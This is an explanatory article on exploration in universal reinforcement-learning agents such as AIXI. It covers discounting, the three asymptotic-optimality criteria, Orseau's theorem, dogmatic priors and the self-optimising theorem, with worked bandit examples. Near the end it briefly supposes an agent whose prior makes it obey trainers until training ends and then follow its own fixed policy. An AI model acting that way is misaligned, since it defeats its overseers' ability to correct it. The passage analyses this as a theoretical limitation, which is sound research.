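# Exploration bonuses and randomisation in universal agents

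## What is a universal agent, and what counts as learning to act optimally?

A universal agent is a mathematical model of an agent that must learn to collect reward while assuming almost nothing about its environment, except that some computer program could generate it. The model belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Marcus Hutter introduced the best-known universal agent, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI is a theoretical ideal that no computer can run, because it weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment at once. In *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates such agents, Aslanides puts the question behind them informally: what would rational behaviour look like if the agent made as few assumptions as possible and had unlimited computing power?

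Unlimited computation does not make it easy to learn to act optimally. An agent that starts out ignorant has to explore, giving up reward it could have now to find out whether something better exists. AIXI explores only while it calculates that exploring is worthwhile, so it can stop too early and act badly ever after. Theorists have therefore added other ways to explore: phases of information-seeking, optimism about the unknown, acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis, and experiments at random times. Comparing these methods requires a precise setting and a precise definition of "learning to act optimally", and the definition is harder to find than one might expect.

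### Environments that never repeat themselves

At each step $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$, and its environment then returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), the doctoral thesis that sets out much of this theory, gives the example of a robot. Its actions move its motors, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

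The history $h_{<t}$ is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ maps each history to an action or to a probability for each action. An environment gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's latest action. The true environment is $\mu$, and $\nu$ is any environment the agent considers possible.

Most of reinforcement learning assumes much more than this. In a finite Markov decision process, the agent can see which of finitely many states it is in, and what happens next depends only on that state and the chosen action. Many Atari games fit this description if we treat the last four screens as one observation. An agent can learn such a game by returning to the same states and trying different actions, and the game restarts when the agent loses. The simplest such process is the multi-armed bandit, a row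 of slot machines with a single state and fixed odds for each arm.

These simplifications need not hold in general environments. What happens next may depend on the entire history, as it does for a shopper who has to remember what is missing at home. The best candidate for a "state" is then the history itself, which never repeats because it grows longer at every step. The rules can also change, since an environment can be a program that follows one rule until step one million and another afterwards. Mistakes can be permanent too, as in Leike's example of a robot that drives off a cliff and cannot try again.

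The theory makes two further assumptions. The first is that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, which form a countable list. This is a weak assumption when the list contains every computable environment, and Leike points out that the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable. The second, more questionable assumption is that the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions. AIXI is incomputable, so no environment on its own list can contain an AIXI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, count this among the theory's fundamental problems. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, have built a version in which the agent also predicts its own actions as part of the world, but the theory of exploration has mostly been developed in the older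 setting.

### Value and the effective horizon

Rewards that go on forever can add up to infinity, so the agent needs a way of weighing them. A discount function gives the reward at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k$, and the weights have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the sum of all weights from step $t$ onwards. The value of a policy in environment $\nu$ is its expected discounted future reward from the current history:

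$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right]$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every step. Without it, all values would shrink towards zero as the remaining weight ran out, so any two policies would eventually have almost the same value. $V^*_{\nu}$ is the highest value any policy can reach in $\nu$ from that history.

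The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry all but a small chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight:

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{H : \Gamma_{t+H}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}$$

Two policies that agree up to the horizon differ in value by at most $\varepsilon$, whatever they do later, so the agent needs to plan only that far ahead. It may also have to continue an experiment for that long to learn that another policy is better.

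The usual choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ with $\gamma < 1$. After $H$ steps, a fraction $\gamma^H$ of the weight remains. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the condition is $0.9^H \le 0.1$, so $H$ must be at least $\ln 0.1/\ln 0.9 \approx 21.9$. The first 22 steps therefore carry about 90% of the weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same calculation gives 230 steps. In both cases, the number of steps does not depend on the agent's age.

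Other discount functions make the horizon grow as the agent ages. With weights $1/k^2$, 90% of the remaining weight falls within a period about nine times the agent's age, so an agent at step 1,000 looks some 9,000 steps ahead. With weights $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$, the horizon grows more slowly, roughly as the square root of age. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, allow for growing horizons partly because people, too, tend to become less short-sighted as they get older. They also found that the discount function determines which kinds of optimality an agent can achieve.

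### From a prior over programs to AIXI

If the agent knew the true environment, it would only have to plan. Since it does not, it starts with a prior, which assigns a positive probability $w(\nu)$ to every environment on its list. Hutter took the prior from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. This prior gives each computable environment a weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore starts out about a thousand times less probable.

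After each step the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Let $e_t$ stand for the observation and reward at step $t$ together. Then the posterior is

$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}$$

where

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

Here $\xi$ is the Bayesian mixture, the average of all hypothesised environments weighted by their current probabilities. A hypothesis's weight doubles if it gave the latest event twice the probability that $\xi$ did, and drops to zero if it gave the event zero probability.

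A Bayes-optimal agent follows a policy that maximises expected reward under the mixture, $\pi^*_{\xi} = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\xi}$. AIXI is the universal case, in which the mixture contains all computable environments, weighted by the program-length prior. To choose an action, it averages over everything that might happen next, assumes that it will again choose the best action in each case, averages over what might follow that, and so on. These averages account for how future observations will shift the posterior, so the agent needs no separate bonus to value information. It experiments when the reward it expects to gain from better later decisions exceeds the reward it expects to give up by experimenting.

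As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments under this prior. In any particular environment, another agent may do better.

A small case shows both how exploration can pay for itself and how it can fail to. Suppose there are two arms. Arm A always pays 0.5, and the agent knows it. Arm B pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent gives the good possibility probability $p$. The discount factor is 0.9. Pulling A forever has value 0.5. If the agent tries B once and finds a payoff of 1, it stays with B and its value was 1. If it finds 0, it goes back to A, and its value was 0.45, because the wasted step carried a tenth of the weight. Trying B is better when

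$$p + 0.45\,(1-p) > 0.5$$

that is, when $p$ exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. With $p$ at 20% the trial has an expected value of 0.56 and the Bayes-optimal agent makes it. With $p$ at 5% the expected value is under 0.48, and the agent pulls A. It will go on pulling A, since A's payoffs carry no evidence about B. At step one million $p$ is still 5%, and if B would in fact have paid 1, the agent has been getting half of what it could have had all along.

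### What a Bayesian agent does learn

The agent in this example is wrong about nothing that it experiences. It expects 0.5 from its own way of acting and gets 0.5. The same holds very widely. For any true environment $\mu$ on the list and any policy $\pi$, as long as the agent follows $\pi$,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1}$$

This is on-policy convergence: in the long run, the agent's estimate of what its own policy will yield is correct.

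This is because the mixture contains the true environment with some positive weight $w(\mu)$, and therefore gives any sequence of events at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability. If the mixture kept making noticeably worse forecasts than $\mu$ forever, the ratio between the two probabilities would fall towards zero, below $w(\mu)$. Its total forecasting loss is therefore bounded. The bound grows with $\log(1/w(\mu))$, which under the universal prior means roughly with the length of the true environment's program. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under these conditions, forecasts of the whole future converge to the truth. Meulemans and colleagues stress that none of this requires the environment to be stationary or to let the agent return to earlier situations. The mixture can even learn to predict a change of rules if past events hold clues to it.

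But the guarantee covers only the policy the agent follows. Another policy may have a higher value in the true environment, but if the mixture underestimates that value, the agent has no reason to follow the policy and so never receives the evidence that would correct the mistake. Leike makes this point right after proving the convergence theorem. It is easy to miss because "the agent's predictions become correct" sounds as if it applies to every policy.

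More data of the same kind may not help either. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts up, the agent can either inspect it, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or skip the inspection and play with a colourful display. An agent that skips the inspection still hears the alarm if it rings, but after any finite stretch of silence its history is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. Any method of inferring from that history what the inspection would have shown has an error of at least one half in one of the possible worlds, and waiting longer does not lower this bound.

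An agent can avoid the problem by taking each relevant action now and then. The consequences of all those actions then fall under its own policy, so on-policy convergence covers them too. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses this reasoning. Its agent runs every highly informative experiment with some probability, so it eventually has little uncertainty about any course of action.

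### Closing the gap to the best policy

The obvious standards for a universal agent all have problems. The agent cannot be expected to act optimally from the first step, because it does not yet know which environment it is in. Pareto optimality, which requires that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one, is too weak, since Leike shows that every policy satisfies it over the class of all computable environments. AIXI maximises average performance over the prior, but which policies are optimal by that standard depends on the prior, which in turn depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), a suitable choice of language makes any computable policy nearly optimal.

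Hutter's early work focused on the long run instead. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of AIXI, he asks whether the agent's average reward, counted from the start, approaches the best possible average. No universal agent can achieve this in every environment. Suppose that in one environment the first action "left" leads to reward 1 forever and "right" leads to reward 0 forever, and that in another the rewards are reversed. The agent can't tell which environment it is in before it acts, so either first action leaves it with reward 0 forever in one of the two.

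Lattimore and Hutter therefore compared the agent with the best policy from the current history, after whatever has already gone wrong. Call the difference the value gap:

$$\Delta_t = V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$$

The gap lies between 0 and 1. A policy is asymptotically optimal if the gap converges to 0 in every environment on the list, and the definitions differ in how it must converge.

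$$\text{Strong:}\quad \Delta_t \to 0 \ \text{ with probability 1}$$

$$\text{In mean:}\quad \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\Delta_t] \to 0$$

$$\text{Weak:}\quad \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Delta_k \to 0 \ \text{ with probability 1}$$

Strong optimality implies both of the others. If the gap goes to zero with probability 1, then so does its average over time, and because the gap never exceeds 1, its expectation also goes to zero. Optimality in mean is equivalent to requiring that, for any positive threshold, the probability that the gap at step $t$ exceeds it goes to zero. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a weaker version of the strong criterion, in which the gap need only end up at or below some fixed $\varepsilon$.

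Changing arm B in the two-armed example shows how these criteria differ. Arm A still gives a reward of 0.5 and the discount factor is still 0.9, but arm B now gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. (This is no longer strictly a bandit, because a bandit's odds never change.) A policy that is certain to stop testing B at some point fails every criterion, because if B improves just after the last test, the policy's gap is 0.5 from then on. A policy therefore has to keep testing B until a test gives 1, then switch to B permanently. All the schedules below eventually find an improved B with probability 1, but they lose different amounts of reward if B never improves.

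Suppose first that the policy tests B at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, independently each time. It will test B infinitely often, because $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit. But a policy's value is an expectation over its own future draws, and at step $t$ the gap from the optimal value is at most $1/(2t)$. This gap goes to zero whatever the draws turn out to be, so the policy is strongly optimal here.

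If the policy instead tests on a fixed timetable, at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the gap is at least 0.05 just before every test. No chance is involved, so neither the gap nor its expectation goes to zero. But the tests get rarer, and each adds only about 0.5 to the sum of the gaps, spread over its own step and the steps leading up to it. The first 10,000 steps contain 100 tests, so the average gap over those steps is about 0.005. This average keeps falling as the number of steps grows, so the policy is weakly optimal, but only weakly.

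For the opposite case, let the policy choose at random at each step $2^n$. With probability $1/n$ it pulls B until the next power of two, and otherwise it pulls A until then. The probability of pulling B at a given step goes to zero over time, so the expected gap does too, and the policy is optimal in mean. But with probability 1, infinitely many of these stretches of B occur. At the end of each, the stretch makes up at least half of all steps so far, so the average gap is around 0.25 or higher and the policy is not weakly optimal.

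So neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other, as Leike argues in general terms. Both allow infinitely many bad mistakes. Optimality in mean requires the probability of a mistake to go to zero, while weak optimality requires the fraction of time the agent spends on mistakes to go to zero. To show that weak optimality does not imply optimality in mean, Leike notes that when neither the policy nor the environment involves chance, taking an expectation changes nothing, so optimality in mean is the same as strong optimality. No deterministic policy is strongly optimal over all computable environments, but for some discount functions, including the geometric, deterministic policies can be weakly optimal. To show that optimality in mean does not imply weak optimality, Leike relies on a standard fact of probability theory, which the powers of two illustrate.

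All three criteria ignore losses from past mistakes because they measure the gap at the current history. In the earlier pair of environments, the first action determines whether the agent receives reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever. The second outcome is a trap, a situation of low reward from which no policy can escape. Once the agent is in it, the best possible value and the agent's value are both 0, so the gap is 0. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in these environments, even one chosen to enter the trap. Regret, which counts the expected reward lost since the first step, includes the loss from entering the trap, but no policy can keep regret low in both environments. A policy that always starts with the same action loses one unit of reward per step in one of them, and a policy that tosses a fair coin for its first action loses half a unit per step, on average,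 in each.

When Lattimore and Hutter proposed the definitions, they noted that an agent would count as optimal even if it had actively worked its way into a "hell" state. They think this problem is probably unavoidable for any learning agent in an environment where mistakes can't be undone, and they add that well-known guarantees for arbitrary finite Markov decision processes share it. The thesis behind the demonstration website, *AIXIjs* (2017), recommends skepticism about asymptotic optimality, which it does not consider a particularly good measure in general environments.

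## Why does a Bayes-optimal agent stop exploring?

A Bayes-optimal agent seems to need no help with exploration, since it already values information by the reward it expects to gain from it. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, defend AIXI in these terms. Exploring too much or too little reduces reward, and AIXI settles the trade-off "automatically, or rather, implicitly". Early on, actions that reduce its uncertainty count as high-reward actions. AIXI values only information it can use, whereas a novelty bonus would also reward surprising but useless observations. Once AIXI is certain enough, it "naturally stops exploring".

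On this account, the agent acts well by stopping. But it uses its current beliefs to decide when it has explored enough, and those beliefs may be wrong about what it no longer observes. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would still be weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter recount that Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising because people normally assume that Bayesian agents resolve the exploration-exploitation dilemma in a principled way.

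### The last trial

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) works through a case small enough to calculate by hand. It uses the two arms from the previous section: A always gives a reward of 0.5, and B's reward may change permanently from 0 to 1 at some unknown step. The agent now has a prior and tests B only when the expected reward justifies it, rather than on a timetable.

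The prior assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that B never yields reward. It assigns probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to the hypothesis that B starts yielding reward at step $i$, counting from 0. These probabilities are 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2 and so on, and they sum to 1/2. The discount factor is again 0.9.

Pulling A forever is worth 0.5. If the agent instead tries B at step 0, there is a 1/4 chance that B pays 1 and will go on doing so. Otherwise the agent loses one step, a tenth of the total weight, and returns to A:

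$$0.25 \cdot 1 + 0.75 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.5875$$

So the agent should explore at the start. Now suppose that it tries B at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every hypothesis on which B would have started paying by then. What remains is the original 1/2 for "never" and a total of 1/204 for all later starting steps. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 102/103 and 1/103. To see the most that another trial could be worth, assume in B's favour that if it is ever going to pay, it will already be paying at the next trial:

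$$\frac{102}{103}\cdot 0.45 + \frac{1}{103}\cdot 1 \approx 0.455$$

This is less than 0.5, so the agent goes back to A. Waiting does not change the calculation, because A's rewards provide no evidence about B. The chance that B has already started giving rewards rises over time, but it never exceeds 1/103.

The turning point comes much earlier than step 100. After a failed trial at step $k$, the chance that B will ever pay is $1/(k+3)$. Another trial can be worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 1/11, the same threshold as for the fixed arm in the previous section. A single failure at step 8 or later therefore ends the agent's exploration permanently. If B starts paying at step 1,000, the agent keeps collecting 0.5 per step when it could collect 1.

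A different prior over the starting step would only postpone this. The probabilities of all possible starting steps add up to at most 1, so the probability left for steps after $k$ must shrink towards zero as $k$ grows. No failed trial counts against the hypothesis that B never gives a reward, so that hypothesis keeps its original weight and eventually dominates.

### Orseau's theorem

A universal agent has far more hypotheses than these, but they do not always keep it exploring. In *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, Orseau (2013) proved that, whatever prior a Bayes-optimal agent has over a class containing all computable environments, it fails to become asymptotically optimal in at least one environment in the class. Orseau calls the cause the "good enough effect". The agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and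 that the expected gain from exploring further is too small to justify it.

Leike's version of the proof starts with an environment $\mu$ in which exploring loses reward and gains nothing. Action A gives a reward of 1/2. Action B leads into a corridor where every reward is 0, and then back to the start. The corridor is longer the later the agent enters it. If the agent enters at step $t$, the corridor lasts long enough to use up all but a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, that means 44 steps if the agent enters at step 100, and 88 if it enters at step 10,000. The best policy is to choose A forever, which has value 1/2.

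Suppose the agent enters the corridor infinitely often. Each time it enters, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$, since nearly all the weight falls on steps with no reward. By on-policy convergence, the agent's estimate of this value approaches the true value, so its estimates at these times must also approach zero.

But the estimate cannot fall that far. The environment $\mu$ involves no chance, and it gives probability 1 to everything the agent actually experiences, so its posterior weight never drops below its prior weight $w(\mu)$. The agent therefore always has a plan available, "choose A forever", that is worth 1/2 if $\mu$ is the true environment. Since rewards are never negative, it follows that

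$$V^*_{\xi}(h_{<t}) \;\ge\; w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\,V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \;\ge\; \frac{w(\mu)}{2}$$

This lower bound is fixed and positive, but an estimate that approaches zero would eventually fall below it. The assumption is therefore false, so after some step $t_0$ the agent never enters the corridor again.

A second environment behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $t_0$, after which action B gives reward 1 at every step. It is computable, because its program is the program for $\mu$ with one number added. The agent has the same history in both environments, since A gives reward 1/2 in each and the agent no longer chooses B. From $t_0$ onwards it gets 1/2 per step when it could get 1, so the value gap is 1/2 at every step. The gap's average over time therefore tends to 1/2, and the agent is not even weakly optimal.

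The designer chooses the prior first, and the step $t_0$ depends on it. A designer who learned of the troublesome environment could give it more weight, and the agent might then explore for longer. But it would still stop at some later step, and another environment would change after that. The same argument applies to every prior fixed in advance. The usual remedy, which Meulemans and colleagues repeat in their account of AIXI, is to add exploration that the agent's calculation of expected reward would not recommend.

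Orseau's theorem does not imply that such environments are likely. Under the agent's prior, a change just after it stops looking is so improbable that continuing to look would lower its expected reward. A Bayes-optimal agent still has the highest possible expected reward under its prior.

### A prior that forbids exploring

The agent in Orseau's proof may explore for a very long time before it stops, but Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter constructed priors under which a Bayesian agent may never explore at all. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, they show that for any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, there is a universal prior that makes the agent stick to $\pi$.

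The construction takes an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and adds one environment, $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ gives every event the same probability as $\xi$ does. After the first deviation, $\nu$ gives reward 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The new mixture weights $\nu$ and $\xi$ in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$, where the designer chooses a small $\varepsilon$.

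While the agent follows $\pi$, nothing that happens can favour $\xi$ over $\nu$, because they agree about all of it. The ratio therefore stays at 1 to $\varepsilon$. If the agent deviates, it expects 0 from $\nu$ and at most 1 from $\xi$, so the value of deviating is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 < \varepsilon$$

As long as the agent expects more than $\varepsilon$ from following $\pi$, its only optimal action is the one $\pi$ prescribes. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that its first deviation from $\pi$ leads to hell, so it keeps following $\pi$ even if it expects a value of only 0.02 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because the fear of hell makes the agent follow an arbitrary ideology.

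The dogmatic prior is still a universal prior and gives every computable environment a positive weight. It corresponds to measuring program length in a different programming language. This change can look harmless because, for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, any program in the original language needs only 7 extra bits to run in the new one.

A dogmatic prior can make an agent perform badly even on simple tasks. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the prior makes it follow a policy $\pi$ that gets only every third bit right. Its average reward is then 1/3, which is worse than guessing at random. A dogmatic prior can also keep the agent on any bandit arm, or in any loop of a Markov decision process, that has a positive expected reward. In the prediction task, an agent that cares only about the next reward deviates from $\pi$ when it can tell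 that $\pi$ will predict the wrong bit, because following $\pi$ would earn nothing at that step and the agent ignores later punishment. An agent with a longer horizon keeps following $\pi$ because it expects that deviating would lose it the rewards for future correct predictions.

Such a prior may seem an unlikely choice, and Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages behind it are unnatural. However, there is no accepted definition of a natural language. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines simulate each other, but this required a stationary distribution over the machines, and none exists. One could instead require that programs translate easily to and from some reference language, but someone must still choose that language. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of language may matter in practice. They suggest that the remedy may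 be to train a predictor on as much data from relevant sources as possible and use it in place of a prior chosen by hand.

Leike and Hutter argue that a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring because of discounting. An agent that values the near future more than the distant future has to start exploiting early, when it knows little and depends heavily on its prior.

### Why passive prediction is different

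Solomonoff's theory of prediction uses the same kind of prior without this problem, because a predictor that only observes a sequence sees the next symbol whatever it predicts. Suppose it gives 99% of the weight to a false hypothesis and 1% to the true one, and both are deterministic. The bad prior causes one mistake, at the first symbol on which the two disagree, and that symbol rules out the false hypothesis.

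When Solomonoff's method predicts a deterministic computable sequence, the length of the shortest program for the sequence limits the number of mistakes. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, so it adds at most a constant number of mistakes. Such results are called invariance theorems. The constant can be large, and a language in which the shortest program has more than $m$ bits gives no guarantee of fewer than $m$ mistakes. But the predictor eventually stops making mistakes because it keeps receiving evidence.

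An agent's actions partly determine what evidence it sees. The hypotheses in the dogmatic prior differ only in what they predict after an action the agent does not take, so none of its observations can distinguish between them. Leike concludes that AIXI can have no invariance theorem and is a "relative" theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of prior.

### What the self-optimising theorem requires

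Hutter had earlier proved the self-optimising theorem, a positive result about a Bayes-optimal agent that takes over from another policy. The theorem can seem to contradict Orseau's result.

Suppose that some policy $\pi$ acts in the true environment $\mu$ and produces a history. Suppose also that for each step $t$ there is a policy $\pi_t$ that could take over at that point, and that its value gap would go to zero as $t$ grows, whichever environment on the agent's list were the true one. Then the gap of a Bayes-optimal agent that took over at step $t$ would also go to zero in $\mu$. The reason fits in one line, with all values taken at the history $h_{<t}$:

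$$w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\left(V^*_{\mu} - V^{\pi^*_{\xi}}_{\mu}\right) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\left(V^*_{\nu} - V^{\pi_t}_{\nu}\right) \;\to\; 0$$

The left side is one term in the Bayes-optimal agent's average gap over all hypotheses. No term is negative, so the left side cannot exceed that average. The Bayes-optimal agent has the highest average value of all policies and therefore the smallest average gap, so its average gap is at most that of $\pi_t$, which goes to zero. With probability 1 the posterior weight of $\mu$ does not go to zero, so the Bayes-optimal agent's gap in $\mu$ must go to zero.

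Leike describes the theorem as a source of great confusion, because Hutter's original statement was not explicit about where the histories come from. They come from $\pi$, which works as an exploration policy. If $\pi$ has explored thoroughly, a Bayes-optimal agent that starts from its history will act well, but the agent would not necessarily have gathered that experience itself.

That conclusion requires the condition to hold on the histories that the Bayes-optimal agent produces when it acts alone. In the two-armed case with a fixed arm B, no number of pulls of A reveals whether B is good or bad. A policy that tries B now has a gap of 0.05 if B is bad, and a policy that never tries it has a gap of 0.5 if B is good. Delaying the trial or randomising it trades one gap against the other, but no policy brings both to zero. The condition therefore fails, and the theorem gives no guarantee.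 *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* states more generally that the policies the theorem needs don't exist for the class of all computable environments.

As a possible solution, Leike considers exploring until step $t$ and then switching to the Bayes-optimal policy. There is a suitable time to switch, when the Bayes-optimal policy has come close enough to the best policy in the true environment, but the agent cannot identify it because it does not know the true environment.

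The theorem does apply to the Bayes-optimal agent's own histories in one class, finite Markov decision processes in which the agent can always return to every state. Here $\pi_t$ can ignore the past and explore everything again, which takes a fixed number of steps for any desired level of confidence. If the effective horizon grows without limit, the share of the remaining discount weight that falls on those steps becomes negligible. Suppose exploring takes 1,000 steps. With discount weights $1/k^2$, those steps carry about 0.1% of the remaining weight at step one million. With geometric discounting and $\gamma = 0.99$, they carry more than 99.99% of it at any age. Hutter used this argument to prove that a Bayes-optimal agent with a growing horizon, whose hypotheses include only processes of this kind, is strongly asymptotically optimal. With a bounded horizon the result fails, and a prior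 similar to the dogmatic one can again keep the agent from exploring.

### Defect or sensible judgement?

Stopping exploration too early for asymptotic optimality can be sensible, as a family of bandits from Leike shows. In a version with 101 arms, the first arm pays 0.99, one of the other 100 pays 1, and the rest pay 0. The agent doesn't know which arm pays 1, and would have to try about 50 on average to find it. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying an unknown arm is worth at most 0.901, even if the agent were sure to find the best arm on the next step, while staying with the first arm is worth 0.99. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore never tries another arm, so its value gap stays at 0.01 forever and it fails every version of asymptotic optimality.

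Cohen and colleagues argue that in a dangerous world, an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will end up destroyed or incapacitated. They therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing something enormous.

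On the web forum LessWrong, Dai asked why the paper did not recommend Bayes-optimality over asymptotic optimality, instead of calling for more theory on the "parenting" of artificial agents. According to the reply, the two are compatible because in the simplest version of parenting, a parent helps a Bayes-optimal agent.

However, this defence of stopping depends on how good the prior is. An agent with a dogmatic prior also judges deviation too risky, but its estimate of the risk comes from the choice of a programming language, and nothing it experiences while it follows the prescribed policy will change that estimate. The policy it follows may be more dangerous than deviating. A Bayesian agent can also stop exploring when exploration isn't dangerous. In the example with the failed trial at step 100, another trial would waste at most one step.

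Forcing the agent to explore during a training period, then letting it act freely, may not correct a bad prior. A participant in *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, another LessWrong discussion, doubts that the agent could unlearn the prior this way, and the construction of the dogmatic prior supports the doubt. The policy $\pi$ can be "do as the trainers say until training ends, then do only this". The threat of hell then applies to the first deviation after training, so nothing the agent experiences during training is evidence against it.

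*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a design that uses the same fear for safety. The agent's prior includes every conceivable environment, so the agent can never rule out that an event it has not yet seen will bring the lowest possible reward from then on. This possibility lowers the value of anything unfamiliar. Mentors do the exploring, and the agent hands control to them less often over time. Its reluctance to experiment does no lasting harm to its learning as long as the mentors show it what it needs to know.

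Whether a Bayesian agent needs additional exploration depends on how far its designer trusts the prior. If the prior is right, forced exploration can only lower the expected reward. If it may be badly wrong, exploration can help protect against the error, and Leike and Hutter recommend adding some. But they doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is the right standard for how much to add, because an agent that met it would have to take actions it knew were very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

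## How often and for how long must an agent explore?

In the earlier example of an arm B that may improve, testing B at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ was enough, because a single pull shows whether B has improved. Leike notes that exploring at this rate also works in multi-armed bandits, where the odds never change. In a general environment, however, a better reward may depend on a long sequence of actions, and it may become available at any time. Leike therefore expects that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, and for an entire effective horizon each time.

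### A reward behind an unbroken run

Lattimore and Hutter show why with two environments in which the only actions are "up" and "down" and the agent observes only its reward. In the environment $\mu$, up always gives 1/2 and down always gives 0. The environment $\nu$ is identical until some step $T$. After that, an unbroken run of downs raises the reward for every down to 1, from the last step of the run onwards.

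The run has to be just long enough to account for more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. This takes 3 steps with a discount factor of 0.9 and 29 steps with 0.99. In the 3-step case, an agent in $\nu$ that plays down forever gets 0 twice and then 1 at every step, which is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$, while playing up forever is worth 0.5.

An agent that tries down once or twice and then gives up learns nothing about which environment it is in, because those steps give 0 in both. Repeating such short trials a thousand times doesn't help. Only a complete run can reveal the difference, and a complete run before step $T$ doesn't show what a run after $T$ would give, so the agent has to keep making complete runs.

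The longest run worth making depends on the alternative. If down gives 0 for $k$ steps and 1 from then on, playing it is worth $0.9^k$, which exceeds the 0.5 from up only for $k$ up to 6. If up gave 0.1 instead, the agent would still gain by going 21 steps without reward, nearly the whole 22-step horizon calculated earlier for this discount factor. Leike's version of the example has a safe action with a small reward and a path that lasts a full effective horizon. Little can be gained beyond the horizon, so an agent that accepts a small gap doesn't need to explore for longer.

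### Why deterministic policies fail

The two environments lead to a short proof that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. Suppose that a deterministic policy $\pi$ is strongly optimal, and let it act in $\mu$. Whenever it is about to begin a complete run of downs, more than a quarter of the remaining weight falls on steps with reward 0, and no other step can give more than 1/2. Therefore

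$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \;\le\; \tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac14\right) = \tfrac38$$

The best value in $\mu$ is 1/2, so the gap at that moment is at least 1/8. If the gap converges to zero, it can be this large only finitely many times, so there is a step $T$ after which $\pi$ never again makes a complete run.

Since $\pi$ never completes a run after $T$, it sees the same rewards and takes the same actions in the version of $\nu$ that changes at this $T$ as it does in $\mu$. It never gets more than 1/2 per step. Playing down forever would be worth at least 3/4 at any step after $T$, so $\pi$ falls short of the optimal value by at least 1/4 from then on. Because this gap never closes, $\pi$ is not even weakly optimal in $\nu$, which contradicts the assumption that it is strongly optimal.

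The environment $\nu$ belongs to the computable class if the discount function is computable. Its program needs only the rules above, the number $T$ and a way to calculate the length of the run. The method resembles Orseau's, but Lattimore and Hutter assume nothing about how the policy chooses its actions. The policy need not be Bayesian or computable.

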